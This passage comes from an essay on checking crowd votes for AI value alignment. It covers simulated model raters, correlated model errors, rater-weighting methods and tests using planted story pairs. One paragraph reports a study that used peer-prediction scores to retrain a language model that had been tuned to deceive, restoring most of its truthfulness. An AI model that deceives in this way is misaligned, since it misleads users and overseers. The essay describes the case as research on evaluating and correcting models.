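Models are also unreliable when they predict what people in other countries think. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Zewail and colleagues, who asked models how an average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral survey and compared their answers with those of 90,802 people from those countries. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as Canada and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Asking in local languages such as Arabic and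 Urdu didn't remove the pattern.

### When votes and predictions come from one model

A developer could also apply the surprisingly popular method to simulated raters by asking one model for both the votes and the predictions. But the gap between the votes and the predictions might then reflect only a difference in how the model handles the two kinds of question.

Suppose a model votes yes on the astronomy story every time and correctly predicts that 70% of people would say yes. The yes vote is then 30 points higher than predicted. Whenever the model always votes for the answer it expects most people to give, that answer will get more votes than predicted. The method will therefore choose the expected majority's answer on all such questions, although it was supposed to help minority views.

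The bias towards "no" can also mislead the method. If it lowers the model's approval of a story from 40% to 25% but leaves its prediction at 35%, "no" becomes surprisingly popular only because of the bias. Changing the wording of the question could reverse the result.

Even without these distortions, simulated raters lack the independent evidence that the method's proof requires. Parents who have tried discipline and curiosity with their own children each bring some evidence of their own. A thousand personas run on one model all draw on the same training. If ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, n raters are worth about as much as

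n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a ρ of 0.1, 1,000 simulated raters are worth about ten independent ones, and at 0.5 they are worth two.

Using models from several companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

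*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to account for such connections. It combines models' answers using information about how one model's answers relate to another's, so that models that tend to answer alike don't count as fully separate votes. Its methods beat a simple majority on artificial data, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, rated chatbot answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, and data from a maternal health program in India.

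*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate models. A model's answer gets a higher score if seeing it makes another model's answer easier to predict, so the correct answers don't need to be known. In one test, the researchers used these scores to retrain a model that had been tuned to deceive, which restored most of its lost truthfulness.

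Those tests mostly used questions with right answers, or ratings as a substitute for them. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, so success there partly means agreeing with another model. On a question about values, the models may agree because they all learned from the same parenting articles. Each model's praise of curiosity would then help predict the others' praise and earn a good score, whether or not curiosity is wiser. Correcting for similarity between models can't remove a belief they all share.

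### Using models before people vote

A developer could let simulated raters do part of the voting and use human votes to correct them. In the best case, this reduces the number of people needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between people's votes and those of their simulated counterparts. A study that needed 300 people could then use 288 at the average correlation of 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found, or 153 at a correlation of 0.7. Researchers should measure the correlation on a small sample of wisdom votes before spending money on a large simulated crowd.

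Simulated raters could also help choose which of the 3,570 pairs to put to people. The developer should send people some pairs at random as well as those on which simulated raters disagree, because selecting only by disagreement would miss pairs that divide people while the models are unanimous. The random pairs would show how often that happens.

Models are more clearly useful for preparing the materials. One model can draft a reversed story for every pair, which people who hold the old value can then correct. Others can look for unclear cards. For example, the participant behind the card "Religious Adherence" said it should apply only to fellow Christians. A researcher could ask several models whether the card tells a chatbot to encourage a Muslim user to follow Islam, and a yes would show that the card omits this restriction. A person should reread the card if the models disagree, but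 it might still be unclear even if they agree, since models can share a misreading.

A researcher can also rehearse the whole study with simulated raters, some of them deliberately biased. For example, the researcher could instruct 30% of them to approve every story and the rest to judge each story on its merits. The analysis of forward stories, reversed stories and changes for the worse should then estimate automatic approval at 30%. If it gives 10%, the researcher can look for the fault before paying human raters. One possible fault is that the change for the worse sounds so absurd that even the raters instructed to approve everything reject it.

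## How can wisdom votes be checked without a right answer?

When researchers tell 30% of simulated raters to approve every story, they know what the analysis should find, but nobody knows what it should find for real raters. Even if real raters' votes on discipline and curiosity passed every test described so far, a skeptic could still ask how we know those votes measure wisdom.

### Reliable votes can measure the wrong thing

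Psychologists who design tests distinguish reliability, how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from validity, how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. If raters always approved the change when the narrator ended the story happier, another 500 raters like them would produce the same arrows. Their votes would be perfectly reliable but would not be a valid measure of wisdom.

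Reliability limits validity. Suppose a researcher splits the raters at random into two halves, and the halves' approval rates correlate at 0.64 across stories. In the standard theory of test scores, neither half's approval rates can then correlate above √0.64, or 0.8, with anything else, including wisdom. But the correlation with wisdom could also be zero.

Agreement between raters also doesn't show whether they are right. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of stories (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and so do two independent raters who are each wrong 80% of the time. To identify accurate raters from agreement, we have to make an assumption that we can't check from the votes, usually that most raters are right more often than not.

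Researchers who study how people read emotions have a similar problem. In the Eyes Test, people look at a picture of someone's eyes and choose a word for what that person is feeling. According to *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing*, a word counted as correct if at least five of eight judges chose it. Someone who noticed a feeling that most of the judges had missed would lose a point.

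### Working out who is competent from who agrees

Several methods go further and use agreement to decide whose votes should count for more. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed one for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which presents video clips labeled for how bored or confused the person on screen seems, breaks the method into four steps. For wisdom votes, they would be:

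1. Take the majority's answer to each story as provisionally right.
2. Score each rater against those answers.
3. Count the votes again, giving more weight to raters with better scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, which helps correct for acquiescence. If a rater approves 90% of real gains in wisdom and 40% of other changes, their yes multiplies the odds of a real gain by only 2.25 (0.9 ÷ 0.4), while their no divides the odds by 6 (0.6 ÷ 0.1).

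Dawid and Skene's key assumption is that raters' answers are independent once we know the right answer, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. Raters may make mistakes, but not because they share a misleading belief. In 1979, nobody knew whether the procedure would find the true error rates even if this assumption held. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes later proofs that the votes can determine these rates under certain conditions.

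Anthropologists have a related method, cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed for interviews in which the researcher doesn't know the answers. Each person knows the answer to a question with probability D and otherwise guesses among L options, so their chance of being right is

D + (1 − D)/L

On questions with two options, someone who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest gets about 80% right. The theory estimates D, the share of answers each person knows, from how often they agree with others, then gives more weight to people with a high D. Romney and colleagues expect tennis players to agree with one another about tennis more than people who don't play. They also cite Boster's study of Aguaruna people identifying manioc plants. Those who agreed most with others gave the most consistent answers when he asked them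 again. Knowledge could explain both patterns, but so could a mistake everyone had learned from the same teacher.

In this theory, "correct" means correct for the culture. *The relevance of traditional knowledge systems for ethnopharmacological research* defines it as the answer most people give, which is often what an anthropologist wants. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* reports a survey that asked lay women and traditional birth attendants 234 questions. Its first analysis left out skilled birth attendants to find out whether the community shared a theory of its own. A health program needs to know what people believe about bleeding after childbirth, but their agreement doesn't show how to stop it. Applied to wisdom votes, the theory would estimate the shared opinion that MGE was designed to go beyond.

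In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) used questions with known answers to test whether people who make decisions similar to other people's are more accurate.

| Judgment | People | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer in images of lesions | 40 dermatologists | 0.83 |
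| Geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 0.84 |

They explain the pattern with a short calculation. If one person is more accurate than another by d, and everyone else is right with average probability p, the more accurate person agrees with the others more often by about d(2p − 1). With a 20-point advantage in accuracy, that person agrees 8 percentage points more often when the others are right 70% of the time, but 4 points less often when the others are right 40% of the time. In the second case, ranking the two people by agreement would put the more accurate one lower.

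In all four datasets, agreement was linked to accuracy only in cases where the majority was right. Kurvers and colleagues call the other cases "wicked" and suggest using the surprisingly popular method for them. These are also the cases where a moral graph would have to improve on an ordinary vote.

### Five people who are right

In an invented example, 15 parents judge ten stories. Ten have read the same advice, and five have raised children by both of the values in each story. All 15 judge six of the stories correctly. On the other four, the advice misleads the ten who read it, and only the five experienced parents are right.

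For simplicity, this example gives each parent one accuracy score instead of a separate rate for each kind of mistake. A parent's vote has weight ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is that score. A perfect score would give infinite weight, so the calculation treats it as 95%.

| | Ten parents who read the advice | Five experienced parents |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 100% |
| Average agreement with the other 14 | 86% | 71% |
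| Score against the majority's answers | 100% | 60% |
| Weight of each vote | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Share of influence before weighting | 67% | 33% |
| Share of influence after weighting | 94% | 6% |

The five experienced parents lose most of their influence because they were right about the four difficult stories. Repeating the steps doesn't help. The experienced parents made 20 mistakes between them if the majority's answers are correct, while the other ten parents made 40 if the experienced parents' answers are correct. The statistics favor the majority's answers because they require fewer mistakes.

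The parents' average accuracy is 73%, so raters who are usually right aren't enough to protect the minority. The method fails because ten parents made the same mistakes for the same reason.

Weighting can even overturn a correct majority. Suppose the experienced parents persuade three of the others on an eleventh story, so that eight of the 15 vote for the right answer. A simple majority vote would accept that answer, but after weighting, those eight have only about 35% of the influence.

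Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that more sophisticated methods rarely beat simple majority voting consistently, partly because majority voting has no weights to estimate from noisy data. MGE's data would be very noisy for estimating weights, because each participant judged only three stories, and Kurvers and colleagues needed about 20 to 30 decisions per person to identify the better judges reliably.

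### Planting pairs with a known answer

A researcher can check raters without rewarding agreement by mixing in some pairs of stories where the wiser choice is clear beforehand. In one story of such a pair, the narrator used to win arguments by saying whatever would hurt most, and now tries to understand the other person. In the other, the narrator has made the opposite change. Raters shouldn't know which pairs are planted.

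The answers can also give Dawid and Skene's method a better starting point than the majority vote. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses the method to combine two language models' labels for code comments, with the initial error rates set from 400 human labels.

The experienced parents' influence depends heavily on which pairs are planted. If the pairs resemble the six easy stories in the example, all 15 parents get perfect scores, and the five experienced parents keep their original third of the influence. If the pairs include the same proportion of difficult stories as the example, the parents who read the advice score 60%, while the experienced parents score 100% and their share of the influence rises to 78%.

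A moral answer usually seems clear because nearly everyone accepts it, so raters can pass a test made of clear cases by knowing the accepted view. The test should include some pairs for which the popular answer is demonstrably wrong. For example, students often expect rereading their notes to help them more than testing themselves, but experiments have found that self-testing leads to better recall a week later. Votes on a story about a student who gives up self-testing for the comfort of rereading would show which raters follow the common belief.

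That pair concerns a means of learning, not a value in MGE's sense. When facts can't settle which value is wiser, the researcher has to choose the answer based on their own moral opinion. Using the scores elsewhere also assumes that people who judge planted pairs well can judge disputed ones well.

### Asking people who have tried it

For the real pairs, a researcher could compare how people who have lived through the situation and people who haven't vote on the same stories. This comparison is useful only if living through the situation taught people something relevant. Kurvers and colleagues warn that the links between accuracy and substitutes for it, such as experience or reputation, are often poorly understood. People may also defend the choice they made. Someone who had an abortion and someone who decided against one have both faced the decision, but each knows what followed from only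 one choice.

If people who had made opposite choices agreed with each other but not with people who had never faced the decision, their agreement would be especially informative. A desire to justify their own choices would not explain it well, although they could still have learned the same wrong lesson.

Tracking people who try a value is harder but more direct. Researchers could randomly assign willing parents to follow either the discipline card or the curiosity card for three months. Under MGE's definition, if curiosity is wiser, parents who have learned to follow it should seldom need to fall back on discipline, while parents who follow discipline should still need curiosity.

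Both groups may report success by the standards of the value they were following. Parents will look for eyes lighting up if they followed curiosity, or finished homework if they followed discipline. The researchers should therefore ask both groups, and the children, about a sense of achievement, the good that the values supposedly share. The results would still depend on whether parents followed the cards, whether three months was long enough, and whether people can judge how the change went.

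Nobody could ethically run such an experiment on abortion decisions, but a developer could ask users months later how a model's advice had worked out. The MGE trial offers no such evidence. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they collected opinions only about the moral graph, not about the behavior of models trained on it.

### What "Informed Autonomy" can show

The closest the trial came to checking votes against experience was the analysis of "Informed Autonomy", the value that rose under PageRank but not under direct votes. It was the most common value in the 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. An advantage of this analysis over the methods based on agreement is that it identified experienced people by what they said about their experiences rather than by their votes.

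However, the value appeared in only about 13 of those 60 conversations (22%). Most of the experienced participants expressed other values, and the conversations covered 20 values in total. Even the participant behind "Religious Adherence" said they would have had an abortion at the time of their pregnancy scare. A researcher who had followed that participant's value through the rankings could have drawn a different conclusion about what people learn from experience.

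Klingefjord and colleagues also don't report how common "Informed Autonomy" was among participants who answered the abortion question without mentioning such experience. If the rate was about 22% in that group too, the value was just common overall. With 60 conversations, the margin of error around 22% runs from roughly 13% to 34%, so only a fairly large difference would be detectable.

According to the abstract, the process "often" brings expert values to the top, but the paper shows how the rank changed for only one value, on one question. Some values will rise as votes arrive whether or not experts hold them. An analyst could draw 60 conversations about abortion at random, find their most common value, and check whether it rose in the same way. If most of a thousand such draws produced a similar rise, the analyst could infer little about experience from the original one.

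Experience is also a rough substitute for expertise here. The abstract refers to women who had sought advice about abortion, but the prompt used to select the conversations checked only whether the person had explicitly mentioned having or considering one. It didn't cover whether they had sought advice or how the advice had turned out. It would also miss the many people who keep the experience private.

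A better analysis of the same data would compare the wisdom votes cast by the people in these conversations (up to 180) with other participants' votes on the same stories. This would show whether experienced people judged the changes differently, not just which values they expressed in interviews.

### Are the values wise for every question?

When picking cards that would be wise to apply to their question, participants chose 38.2% of the cards from that question and 38.3% of those from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalize, but participants may have ignored the question and picked the cards they liked. Under either explanation, participants would pick a card about helping people think for themselves equally often for abortion, homework and the January 6th riot. They were selective, rejecting more than 60% of the cards, but the averages don't show whether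 they judged how well each card fit the question.

The software may also have helped to equalize the rates, because it showed participants only the six eligible cards closest to their own value. Someone who had chosen the abortion question was therefore unlikely to see a card from the riot question that clearly didn't fit the value they had just expressed.

A new trial could include cards that suit one question but not another. For example, a card about giving exact technical details might suit the question about the rioters' weapons but do little for a frightened girl considering an abortion. If participants choose this card 60% of the time for the first question and 10% for the second, they are judging how well cards fit the question. Equal rates for the other cards would then be good evidence that those values generalize. If participants choose this card equally often for both questions,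 the original result is weak evidence about wisdom.

### Practicing on factual questions

A developer could test a method on factual questions, where its mistakes are visible, before using it on moral ones. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people how likely each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was to be true. A randomly chosen person was right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote was right nearly 70% of the time with ten or more ratings per claim.

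The researchers then used 600 of the claims to learn how biased and overconfident each person was. After correcting for this, they could classify the other 600 with about 82% accuracy when each claim had at least 50 ratings. Applying the same correction to everyone gave no improvement. A method that inferred each person's accuracy without any right answers did about as well as the individual corrections. Weighting people by how much they agree with others can therefore work, at least on questions where the average person does better than chance.

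A test for MGE should keep its format. Each story would describe someone who changed their mind about a fact, and raters would say whether the person had become better informed. In some stories the person would move from a common mistake to the truth, for example by giving up rereading in favor of self-testing as a way to study, and in others the person would move from the truth to the mistake. If there were enough stories that most raters judged wrongly, the developer could compare how often simple majorities, PageRank, weighting by agreement and the surprisingly popular method give the right answer. The same stories could also show how much more often raters accept false claims when they are well written.

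A developer who used these results to weight raters would be assuming that people who judge facts well also judge wisdom well. Even closely related skills don't transfer perfectly. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* reports that choosing people by their screening test scores only modestly improved a group's accuracy on a real-world face identification task. General knowledge and wisdom are presumably less closely related. Philosophers' training, for example, didn't protect them from order effects in moral judgments.

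Using the results only to choose a method requires the weaker assumption that raters make similar kinds of mistakes on factual and moral questions. Even that assumption could be wrong, because few people have a personal stake in whether Harrisburg is a state capital. Some practice questions should therefore concern facts that embarrass one political party or the other, so that party loyalty affects the answers as it might on a question about abortion.

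Failing this practice test would be more informative than passing it. A method that can't recover the truth about rereading when most raters are wrong gives a developer no reason to let it overrule a majority about curiosity. If the method passes, the developer can try it on values next, using planted pairs and experienced raters to check whether it works there too.
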